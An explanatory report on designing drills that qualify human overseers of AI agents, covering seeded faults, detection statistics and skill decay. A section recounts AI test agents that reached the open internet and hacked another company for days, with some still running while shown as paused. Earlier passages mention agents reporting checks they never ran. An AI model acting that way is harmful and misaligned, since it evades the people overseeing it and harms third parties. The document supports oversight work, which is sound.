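Before the company can lift the engineer's restriction, she has to pass a new drill on silent corruption. Somebody must decide which faults go into it, how she will meet them and what she has to do about each one. The work has seven steps:

1. List the ways the system can fail, using a hazard analysis and past incidents.
2. Choose the failures that the overseer must handle.
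3. Write a scenario for each, with the first visible cue, the correct action and the time allowed.
4. Hide the faults among ordinary work.
5. Run the whole chain, from noticing the fault to a confirmed safe stop and a report.
6. Debrief the overseer.
7. Record the conditions as well as the results.

US airlines have a method that suits the first three steps. The voluntary Advanced Qualification Program lets an airline replace fixed training hours with a programme based on its own study of what its staff do. Under the FAA's guidance, *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), the airline begins with a job task analysis, in which it divides a job into phases, tasks and subtasks and numbers each one. "Perform Rejected Takeoff", for example, is task 2.4. Lessons and test items keep the same numbers, so an examiner can trace any test item to the part of the job it covers.

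### Choosing the failures

An analysis of the engineer's job might include the task "stop the agent", with three subtasks: pause it, confirm that nothing is still running, and call the database administrator. The company then does a hazard analysis to work out how each action could go wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, lists four ways an action can be unsafe: someone fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends it too soon or too late.

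The engineer might fail to pause the agent during a mass deletion, or she might pause it halfway through a conversion and leave half a table in the old format. The drill therefore needs at least one case in which she should let the agent finish. Otherwise, she could pass by pausing it whenever she felt uneasy.

The company also needs a list of the agent's own mistakes. The best sources are the company's incident log, its near misses and the supplier's list of known faults. General weaknesses of language models can suggest more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions fabricated answers, losing track of a task over long contexts, and misstated confidence. An examiner could use these to write drills in which the agent reports a check it never ran, or makes a change that ignores a restriction the engineer set several hours earlier.

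The engineer's drill should leave out some of the failures on the list. If software can block any change that deletes a column still in use, the company should have the software block it. If she cannot see a failure on her screen, or has no power to stop it, the company needs to change the screen or her permissions, because testing her on it would only confirm that she fails.

The FAA has airlines rank the remaining tasks by rating each one in two ways. A task is critical if doing it badly would seriously affect safety, and it is a currency task if people stay proficient by doing it in normal work. Critical tasks that people don't practice in normal work get the highest priority. The engineer may never have paused the agent mid-job, so pausing should come near the top of her list.

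### Writing a scenario

For each task, an airline writes down exactly what the person must do, under which conditions, and how well. The table uses invented details to show how the engineer's examiner could do this for one silent corruption.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | 3.2, stop a change that silently corrupts data |
| Fault | A request to convert one supplier's prices also converts those of two others |
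| First visible cue | The row comparison lists 4,180 changed rows, but the request covers 1,310 |
| Correct action | Refuse the change, pause the agent, confirm that related jobs have stopped, call the database administrator, write a report |
| Time allowed | 15 minutes, when the next billing run starts |
| Conditions | By day, one queue, 50 changes, no warning from the agent |
| Complication | A colleague approved a similar change an hour ago, and it is still running |

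The clock starts when the cue reaches her screen, because she could not have noticed the fault any earlier. The examiner should base the time limit on when the harm would occur, which here is when the billing software would use the wrong prices. If the examiner based it on how long experienced staff take, everyone might pass and still be too late to prevent the harm. If nobody can act in time to prevent it, the company has to slow the agent down or delay the billing run.

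Two colleagues who did not write the fault should try the drill first, without a time limit. If they can't agree that the change is wrong, the examiner should drop it. Agreement is easier on databases than in some other fields. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts software, where programs can check much of an agent's output, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it. A drill for overseers of a legal agent would need several lawyers to settle the answers in advance.

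### Familiar emergencies at unexpected moments

In the March drills, the engineer knew she was being tested, a weakness that airline training shares. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) studied its effect in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots regularly practise: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear at low altitude and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable one.

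The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the emergencies in their familiar form. Their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* notes that they also reacted more slowly, and that startle as well as surprise may explain part of the decline, but the experiment included no physiological measurements that could separate the two.

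Casner and his colleagues concluded that pilots get plenty of practice in responding to an emergency, but little in recognising one and choosing the response. The press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) links this to recent fatal crashes in which pilots did not apply skills they had learned in training. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* describes an earlier crash, Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009, in which the crew pulled the stick back during an unexpected stall and overrode the automatic safety system.

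The crew of a stalling aircraft has seconds to react, whereas the engineer usually has minutes, so startle probably matters less for her. Recognizing the problem matters just as much for her as for the crew. If the examiner announces a drill on silent corruption, the engineer will open every row comparison that morning, and the result will not show whether she opens them on other days.

A 2018 Dutch simulator experiment compared predictable and varied practice for 20 airline pilots, who rehearsed engine and rudder failures in a largely unfamiliar type of light aircraft. Ten pilots knew in advance which failure was coming and how to respond, and repeated each failure in much the same form. The other ten at first knew only that something would go wrong, and they practised the failures in mixed order with varied timing and wind. All the pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually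 lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

The difference is large, but the experiment was small. Practice lasted about half an hour and the test came soon afterwards, so the advantage may not last. The researchers changed predictability and variety together, so they can't tell which helped. The two groups of pilots did not differ significantly when they met a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither had practised. Varied drills may help the engineer recognise silent corruption in an unfamiliar table, but this experiment gives no reason to think they would prepare her for payments.

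The FAA allows variety while keeping the test consistent. For a first qualification, the airline specifies which conditions and complications each pilot will face. For later checks, it can choose them from a longer list. The engineer's examiner could likewise keep task 3.2 fixed but change the table, the size of the error, the time of day and the complication each time. The engineer should know which month the drills will happen, but not the days or the faults.

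### Rare faults

Even an unannounced drill can be too easy if it contains too many faults. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who seldom find anything seem to start deciding sooner that nothing is there.

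Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a simpler explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let people take back their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggests that people had pressed the "no target" key out of habit and noticed a moment too late. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves, so both explanations may be partly right. The company could easily act on Fleck and Mitroff's explanation by holding each approval for a minute so that the engineer can withdraw it.

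The engineer's drills in March contained 30 faulty changes among 150, or 20%. In the three weeks of supervised live work before them, 2 of 750 changes were faulty, or about 0.3%. Faults were 75 times as common in the drills as in her job. If rarity affects her as it affected the people in these experiments, her hit rate of 90% overstates how well she would catch faults in live work.

A short drill cannot test an overseer on faults that are as rare as they are in live work. At the live rate, she would have to review 3,750 changes to see ten faults, which would take 75 working days at 50 changes a day. The only practical way to test her on rare faults is to spread them through her real work.

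Airports test screeners through threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Screeners who report a projected threat get a message that it was a test, and those who miss one are told they missed it. The threat isn't really in the bag, so a miss does no harm. Screeners get more practice at finding threats, and the airport learns which ones each screener catches.

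The engineer's company could seed one fault per 100 live changes. She would meet one about every two working days, or ten in four weeks. Faults would still be nearly five times as common as without seeding, so the results would show how she works while seeding continues. If the company then stopped seeding, it couldn't assume she would stay as alert.

### Running the drill to the end

The FAA prefers full scenarios because, by its account, most accidents come from a chain of errors that builds up over a flight. Older training tested one manoeuvre at a time, which artificially stopped errors from building up. A drill that ends when the engineer clicks "refuse" has the same fault, because she may refuse the bad price conversion within a minute yet never discover that her colleague's earlier change is still running.

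Overseers should confirm a safe stop using something other than the stop button. In the scenario above, the engineer should check the database's own list of active jobs, because the agent's screen may display "paused" while a job it started is still running. She then has to reach the database administrator and report what happened, which tables it affected and what remains uncertain. The administrator should take part in the drill and respond as they would on a normal day, even if they would not answer. The FAA likewise evaluates crews as well as individual pilots.

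The examiner should time each stage separately, because delays at different stages need different remedies. An overseer who notices the fault after two minutes but takes forty to reach the administrator needs a better telephone list, while one who takes thirty-five minutes to notice it needs more practice in reading the evidence. The FAA requires airlines to grade individual items on a finer scale than pass or fail, and its sample scale depends largely on whether the crew recognised and corrected its own mistakes.

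The debrief should be on the same day as the drill. The examiner asks the engineer what she saw and why she acted, and only then shows her the fault, because knowing what it was may change her memory. Together they can work out whether a miss came from her habits, the screen or the procedure. The company should decide before the drill what she may repeat after a failure, how much extra training she gets and when it will stop offering retests, so that a shortage of staff can't influence those decisions.

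The entry in an overseer's record should include the hour, the workload, any equipment problems, the share of faulty changes, the complication, and whether she knew the date or the type of fault in advance. Stopping 8 of 10 faults on an announced morning, when one change in five is faulty, is weaker evidence of her ability than stopping 8 of 10 over a month of ordinary work.

### Four kinds of exercise

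A company can rehearse without seeding faults, and some exercises need only a meeting room. The FAA has a useful rule for deciding when a meeting room is enough. People can demonstrate knowledge in a classroom if it does not depend on operating conditions, but they must demonstrate performance somewhere equivalent to the real workplace.

| Exercise | What happens | What it can test | What it cannot test |
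|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | People talk through an invented incident | Whether they know their roles, and whether the plan has gaps | Whether anyone would notice the incident or act in time |
| Simulator drill | The overseer works on a copy of the system that contains planned faults | Detection, decisions and the full stop, even in dangerous emergencies | Alertness over weeks of uneventful work |
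| Seeded faults in live work | Software adds harmless faults to the real queue | Detection at the normal pace, with normal distractions | Emergencies too disruptive to stage during real work |
| Proof drill | A team reconstructs one past case from its records | Whether the records show what happened and who decided it | Whether the overseer would catch the next fault |

A table-top exercise is the easiest way to find gaps in a plan, such as nobody knowing who is authorised to switch the agent off at a weekend. It is good preparation for the other exercises, but it should never count towards a qualification because participants already know that something has gone wrong, so it doesn't test whether they would notice.

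Simulators suit emergencies that are too dangerous to stage in real work. Halldale's *Training Drone Operators to Handle the Unexpected* describes one under development in Poland. Instructors will choose the terrain and weather, then introduce an unexpected event. The project runs until March 2029 and has no results yet. The engineer's simulator could be much simpler, because a copy of the databases and the review screen reproduces most of what she sees at work.

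Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on technology governance, proposes the proof drill in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. A team has a limited time to rebuild one recent case in which an AI system's output changed a consequential step. The finished file must contain:

- a timestamped trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- the system in force at the time, including the model version, its instructions, key settings and approvals of important changes
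- the main information behind the outcome, and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks they made, monitoring results, and the reasons for any later changes

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours to produce the file as a starting point for some kinds of work, though the limit depends on the risk. Failing to produce it does not prove wrongdoing, but someone has to repair the gap and the company has to test it again. He supports the idea with a hypothetical complaints department rather than a trial, but the logic is sound. If an inspector asked about a change that the engineer approved in May, the company would need to know which release of the agent proposed it and what her screen showed.

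A proof drill tests the company's records but not the engineer's judgment, since even a perfect file can document a bad decision. An outsider should choose the case at random, because a company that chooses its own will be tempted to pick one with tidy records.

### A scenario from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI took about another week to find out that its own agents were responsible.

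*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the order of events. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company about the attack. On 19 July OpenAI linked suspicious activity on its own systems to its tests and began revoking the affected credentials. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. Reuters' sources said the companies first made contact later than 16 July, on or around 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

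Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team noticed in late May, long before July, that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Detection therefore has to include passing an observation on to people who may need it weeks later.

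The table presents these events as a simulator drill for an AI developer's night and weekend staff, with illustrative times. The scenario leaves out how the agents got in because participants need to know only what they would see from their own side.

| Time | What participants see | What they should do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 09:00 | Network traffic from a test that should have none. No alarm sounds | Notice it, pause the test and search earlier reports for similar cases | 30 minutes |
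| 09:30 | The control panel shows "paused", but some agents are still active | Cut off their network access and credentials, then confirm the stop from a separate log | 15 minutes |
| 11:00 | Another company announces a break-in by unknown AI agents | Ask whether the agents could be their own, and compare times and credentials | 1 hour |
| 12:00 | The usual contact at that company does not answer | Reach its security team by another route and explain what is known and what is not | 1 hour |

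The decision at 11:00 is the most important one. Staff who read about an attack on another company will ask whether they are victims too. The drill should teach them to also ask whether their own system is the attacker, and to warn the other company before they are certain. In some versions, the announcement should be unrelated to the test, so that staff don't learn to claim responsibility for every attack they read about.

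The limits are short because, according to Metz and Stone, OpenAI's agents carried out much of the intrusion within 13 hours, so a weekly review would have been useless. The archive of earlier reports should include one about a test that reached the internet in May, among many reports that turned out to be harmless. The May report looks obvious in hindsight, so showing it alone would be unfair to the real staff and make the drill too easy for the trainees.

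Better drills might not have been enough in July, because OpenAI ran these tests without the automatic systems that normally review and block risky activity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A developer should switch on such safeguards first, then rehearse what staff do when the safeguards fail. The report also includes a plan to centralise incident response, and a drill on a Saturday would test whether the central team responds at weekends.

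### Objections to seeded faults

The most serious objection to seeding faults in live work is that one might take effect. A corrupted price table can hurt people, unlike a picture of a gun in an X-ray image. The engineer's approval gate makes this risk manageable, because software can discard a seeded change after she decides and before it reaches the database. Seeded changes should also disappear if the drill software crashes. Someone outside the drill should keep a list of them and check at the end of each shift that none remains.

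Seeding faults in live work is more dangerous with a veto switch, because the system acts unless somebody stops it. A seeded payment would have to go to an account the company owns, and a routing mistake would send real money to a stranger. For fast or irreversible work, the company should keep seeded faults in the simulator, even though it will learn less about everyday alertness.

Seeding can also do harm indirectly. While the engineer investigates a planted fault, a real one may be waiting in the queue. She may also come to assume that anything alarming is a test. Under the airport method, screeners learn at once when a threat was artificial, so they must treat every other threat as real. The company should likewise tell the engineer at once when a fault was planted, and it should suspend all seeding during a real incident.

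Staff may reasonably object to being deceived. The company can hide the timing of a drill without hiding that drills exist. It should tell overseers that their queue will contain planted faults, roughly how many, and who will see the results, and it should agree these terms with them before the drills start. This makes the drills somewhat less realistic, because overseers who know about the programme may look harder all year round, but that extra scrutiny is a welcome side effect for a safety measure.

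Some evidence suggests that tests of this kind can also backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Some of those who fell for one were taken to a page with training material. They did not become harder to fool, and the page may have made them easier to fool, possibly by giving them a false sense of security. This finding may not apply to overseers, because their job is to find faults and a conversation with an examiner is stronger feedback than an optional web page. Even so, the company should check that its overseers improve, and change or stop the seeding if they don't.

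Overseers can also learn the faults from one another. After a year, everyone will have heard about the supplier whose prices changed. The examiner should retire a fault once a debrief has revealed it, and write new ones from recent incidents. Planted faults may also have giveaways, such as requests that always come from the same test account. To check for these, the company can ask someone to pick out the planted changes without opening the row comparison. If that person does better than chance, overseers could pass by spotting the giveaways.

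Reusing a few faults on purpose shows how much people have memorised. If an engineer stops nine of ten repeated faults but only five of ten new ones of similar difficulty, her company should judge her by the new ones.

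## How much does a drill result prove?

The engineer's hit rate in March, 27 of 30 seeded faults, depended partly on her skill and partly on luck. With 30 other faults of the same difficulty, she might have caught 25, or 29. A confidence interval shows how far luck alone could have moved the score. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives the limits as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

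where p is the observed proportion (0.9), n is the number of faults (30) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Her interval runs from about 74% to 97%. The interval for her false alarm rate, 12 of 120 sound changes, is narrower, at about 6% to 17%, because the drill contained four times as many sound changes as faulty ones.

These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the 30 faults were a random sample of the faults she will meet at work, but the examiner invented them. They also treat each fault as a separate piece of evidence. If ten of the faults were variations on one trick, an overseer who knew the trick would catch all ten, so those ten faults would have tested only one thing.

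### The weak fault type

She caught 7 of 10 silent corruption cases, but the interval for her catch rate is about 40% to 89%, so she might catch nearly nine in ten such cases or fewer than half.

The overseer's overall hit rate in the drill depends on the mix of faults the examiner chose, which was ten of each type. If four in five faults in live work were silent corruptions, and she caught 70% of those and all of the others, her hit rate at work would be 76%.

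It could still be a coincidence that all three misses were silent corruptions. If every fault had been equally hard for her, all three misses would have fallen within one type about 9% of the time. Her training record makes a real weakness more likely, because silent corruption was the only type she had never practised. The company doesn't need stronger proof before it adds a second reviewer, because doing so is inexpensive and easy to reverse.

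### How many faults a drill needs

Her perfect scores on deletions and permissions are only weak evidence that she rarely misses faults. An overseer who misses a share m of faults has a (1 − m)¹⁰ chance of catching ten in a row. That chance is 5% when m is 26%, so ten catches in a row rule out only miss rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a miss rate of 10% or more, she would have to catch 29 in a row.

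| Faults caught in a row | Miss rate not ruled out | Length of drill (20% faults, 50 changes a day) | Chance that someone who catches 99% of faults succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | 1 day | 90% |
| 29 | up to 10% | 3 days | 75% |
| 59 | up to 5% | 6 days | 55% |
| 299 | up to 1% | 30 days | 5% |

Drug researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit on the risk at 3 divided by the number of patients. A drill with ten faults is too small for the rule, which would give 30%, so a company with short drills should use the exact formula. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule works for subgroups, such as one age group. An overseer's subgroups are the fault types,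 and each needs its own count.

The last column of the table shows the drawback of allowing no misses. An overseer who catches 99% of faults would still fail a 29-fault test a quarter of the time. The company could instead use 46 faults and allow one miss, which supports the same claim about a 10% miss rate. The same overseer would pass that test 92% of the time, but it takes about five days.

The engineer's new drill on silent corruption would need 29 faults, so it would involve about as many changes as her entire March drill. A company might reasonably accept a shorter drill where backups can undo the damage.

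### Retakes

An overseer who catches 70% of faults on average has a 15% chance of passing a drill that requires catching at least 9 of 10. With three attempts and no learning between them, her chance of passing at least once rises to 38%.

Retakes help weak candidates more than strong ones, who mostly pass the first time. If half the candidates catch 95% of faults and the other half catch 70%, weak candidates would make up about 14% of those who pass when one attempt is allowed, and 28% when three are. A certificate would therefore be considerably weaker evidence of skill with three attempts allowed.

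Adding up all of an overseer's attempts is fairer than accepting the first good result. If she scores 7, then 8, then 9 out of 10 with no training in between, her total of 24 out of 30 is the best estimate of her hit rate. If she did have training between attempts, the company should give her a longer drill instead of relying on one good score. It could also require two passes in a row, which the weak candidate would manage about 2% of the time and the strong one about 84%.

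### Separating skill from willingness to stop

An overseer can reach a high hit rate by stopping nearly everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore proposes analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's sensitivity (how well she can detect errors) from her response bias (how readily she reports one, given the evidence she perceives). The paper extends the method to unfair outputs, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first.

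In the simplest version of the theory, each change gives the engineer some amount of suspicion. Sound changes usually give her little and faulty ones more, but the two overlap. She stops a change when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound changes, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

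- d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the engineer, Z(0.9) is 1.28 and Z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. A d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell faulty changes from sound ones. Her c of 0 means she leans neither towards stopping changes nor towards approving them. A negative c would mean she stops changes on less evidence, and a positive c would mean she needs more evidence to stop them.

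For silent corruptions alone, with the same false alarm rate, her d′ falls to about 1.8. For deletions, her hit rate of 100% makes d′ infinite. Analysts usually correct for this by adding half a hit and half a miss, but needing the correction is another sign that ten faults are too few.

What the screen shows can change an overseer's threshold without changing her skill. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI support but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Compared with people who had no AI help, their threshold (c) was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation and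 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without AI, but they took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the threshold. The data don't establish this, since all the participants were lay people solving word puzzles. The experiment is still a good reason to run drills on the screen that the overseer uses at work. If the agent labels its own changes "safe", the label might lead her to approve them on less evidence, and a drill on a screen without labels would not measure this effect.

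### When faults are rare

Suppose one live change in 100 is faulty and the engineer's hit and false alarm rates are the same as in the drill. Out of 10,000 changes, 100 are faulty and she stops 90 of them. The other 9,900 are sound and she stops 990 of those by mistake. Only 90 of her 1,080 stops, about 8%, are justified. In the drill, 27 of her 39 stops were justified, or 69%.

At 50 changes a day, she would make about five mistaken stops daily and a justified one roughly every other day. Each mistaken stop makes a colleague wait, and some colleagues will complain, so she might naturally become less willing to stop anything. If her threshold rose to a c of 0.5 with her sensitivity unchanged, her false alarm rate would fall from 10% to 4% and her hit rate from 90% to 78%. Her judgment would appear to have improved because about 17% of her stops would now be justified, but she would miss more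 than twice as many faults.

Whether she should raise her threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Under the theory's assumptions, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a mistaken stop)/(cost of a missed fault)]

where p is the share of changes that are faulty. In the drill, with 20% faults, her c of 0 was ideal if a missed fault costs 4 times as much as a mistaken stop. When one change in 100 is faulty, the same threshold is ideal only if a missed fault costs 99 times as much. If she thought the two mistakes equally bad, her best c would be about 1.8, and she would stop only 30% of faults.

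The company should therefore tell its overseers how much worse a missed fault is than an unnecessary stop. It shouldn't judge them by the share of their decisions that are correct, because someone who approved every change would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the engineer. It also shouldn't judge them by how many of their stops were justified. Instead, it should make stops less disruptive, for example by letting the engineer hold a change for a two-minute check before she decides whether to refuse it.

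A drill with a 20% fault rate makes an overseer look better than she would in live work, because most of her stops are justified and she has little reason to doubt herself. The company can recalculate the share of justified stops for any fault rate, but it can't calculate how weeks of mistaken stops will change her threshold for stopping the system. It could measure that change by seeding faults in live work.

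### Do drill scores predict performance at work?

Radiology has some of the best evidence, because radiologists sit tests made up of cases with known answers. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) compared experienced radiologists' decisions in the clinic about whether to recall women for further tests with their decisions on the same mammograms in a laboratory study. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and more consistently. Gur and colleagues concluded that laboratory readings may poorly represent both clinical performance and the variation between readers.

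This suggests that people don't always perform better in tests than in real work. Radiologists in a laboratory know that their mistakes won't harm patients, and overseers in a drill may likewise take less care than they would with real data. Other comparisons of radiologists suggest that people can also detect more under test conditions, so a company can't correct drill scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

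Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, linked the test results of 41 Australian mammogram readers to their screening work. A typical test contained 60 cases, about 20 of them cancers. In actual screening, these readers found around 60 cancers in every 10,000 cases. The researchers compared each reader's cancer detection rate in the two years before the year of the first test with the rate in the two years after it.

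Readers who caught more cancers in the test tended to improve more at work (correlation 0.69), while those who cleared more of the healthy cases tended to improve less (−0.53). How well readers could tell cancers from healthy cases overall, regardless of their threshold for calling a case suspicious, had almost no relation to improvement (0.07). Willingness to call a case suspicious therefore seems to have mattered more than the ability to tell the two apart. But the readers who improved were also better at marking where the cancer was, which a lower threshold alone would not explain.

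The study measured change in performance, so it doesn't show that a good test score means good performance at work. The readers who improved had started from a lower detection rate, and some may only have returned to their usual level. The study also counted cancers found but not healthy women recalled by mistake, which favours readers with a low threshold for recall. A company that validated its drills this way would also need to count mistaken stops.

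Waiting for results from ordinary work is slow. *Look how far we have come* reports about 8 to 15 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries, and says clinical audits can take several years to collect enough data on a reader. The engineer also meets real faults too rarely for a quick answer, and the company would have to find the ones she missed. The company could learn sooner by checking whether overseers who do well in drills also catch more of the faults seeded in their live work.

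### Testing the whole arrangement

A rival view is that the company should test the person, the AI system and the procedure together, because harm depends on all three. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce errors. In 10,000 changes, the engineer would prevent 90 faults but also make 990 mistaken stops, which her hit rate alone would not show. She improves matters only if a missed fault is more than 11 times as bad as a mistaken stop.

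Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a method for such a test. They qualify an AI agent together with an "oversight policy", a rule for which of its outputs go to a human. Their example is a set of 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers and gives its confidence. The system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Overall reliability is then

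R = (share accepted × success rate of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it, unchanged, on the other half. An arrangement qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the 76% target. One agent, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2% but failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Under the same rule, the engineer's score of 27 out of 30 would not qualify her if the target were an 80% hit rate.

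The method can reveal differences that a test of the agent alone would miss. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered almost equally well without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better.

It also shows that a better overseer may improve reliability very little. Sonnet 5's arrangement had an estimated reliability of 85.6%. With perfect reviewers, the figure would rise only to about 88.6%, because the remaining mistakes are in answers that no reviewer sees. If the engineer's company sent her only the changes the database agent was unsure about, she would never see a change that silently corrupted data if the agent was confident in it, and no drill that tested her skill would expose that problem.

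The main weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review succeeds 90% of the time rather than measuring the reviewers' performance, although the cases sent to review may be unusually hard. They acknowledge this and calculate the lowest success rate at which each arrangement would still qualify. That rate is 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which leaves almost no room for a tired or inexperienced reviewer in the GPT-5.6-Luna arrangement.

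Even with measured reviewers, the result would be an average. If one reviewer succeeds 95% of the time and another 70%, the arrangement may qualify on average but fall short whenever the second is on duty. The basic method also counts every failure equally, so a deleted customer database counts the same as a misspelt column name unless the company adds a separate limit on serious harm. If the arrangement fails, the overall figure doesn't show whether to retrain the reviewer, redesign the screen or replace the agent.

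A drill of the individual, by contrast, can show that the engineer is weak at catching silent corruption, but not how often the agent makes such mistakes, whether they reach her, or whether the backup works when she misses one.

A company can connect the two tests by using the lowest acceptable success rate as the target for its drills. The drill should then use cases that the agent's confidence rule would send to review. A case should count as a success only if the final result is right, so rejecting a bad change is not enough if the corrected version is also wrong.

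## When should a qualification expire?

The engineer's qualification expires on 30 September 2026 because her skill may fade, or earlier if the agent or the review screen changes. Repeated drills can show how fast skill fades, but a supplier may replace a model at any time.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) covers 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned something and then stopped using it. It measures their loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. The loss was close to zero on the day of training and about 1.3 standard deviations after more than a year (the abstract gives 1.4). At that point, the average person scored lower than about 90% of the group originally did.

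The figure for gaps of more than a year comes from only three results, and the averages for shorter gaps don't rise steadily. The average loss was 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.4 after three to six months. Skills don't improve with disuse, so the uneven averages probably reflect differences in the tasks studied at each interval, and a company can't use them to set an expiry date.

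The comparisons between kinds of task are more useful. People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and about three times as much on tasks scored on accuracy as on tasks scored on speed (1.00 against 0.32). Catching a silent corruption is mental work scored on accuracy, so in both comparisons it is the kind of task on which people lost more. People also lost far more when they were later tested under different conditions from their training, although only four results support this. About 88% of the data came from laboratories.

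*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without use, people lost half the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13. If training had raised an overseer's hit rate from 60% to 90%, losing half the gain would bring it down to 75%. However, the analysis covers only skills with a physical component, and reading a row comparison has almost none. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) also warns that researchers still can't say definitively how much skill survives disuse, partly because of weaknesses in study design and measurement.

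### How often to practise for a rare emergency

Resuscitation resembles oversight in that most people who train for it seldom do it. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned participants to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. In each session, participants made two-minute attempts on a manikin, with coaching, until they did well or had tried three times. The researchers tested everyone after a year and rated a participant's CPR as excellent if at least 90% of the chest compressions had the right depth and rate and let the chest rise fully.

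The analysis included 167 participants. Of those who practised monthly, 58% reached this standard, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six and 15% every twelve. The monthly group also had more practice in total, so the trial can't separate the benefit of shorter gaps from that of extra sessions. This hardly matters for a company choosing a schedule, since more frequent sessions normally mean more of them. The 42% of the monthly group who still fell short are a bigger concern.

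Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals and suggested that six months may be enough. The three-month and six-month groups were also close in the trial. The systematic review *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* found that people who spread out their practice generally retained more than those who had a single session. It adds that many of the studies followed people only briefly and that several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

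These studies support short, repeated practice for overseers, but they don't establish how far apart the sessions should be. Chest compressions are a physical routine that begins after someone has recognised the emergency, whereas most of the engineer's job is recognising that there is one.

### People who keep working beside automation

The engineer approves changes every day between drills, but she may still lose her skill at the work the agent now does for her. Pilots and doctors who work with automation are a closer comparison to her than people who have stopped working.

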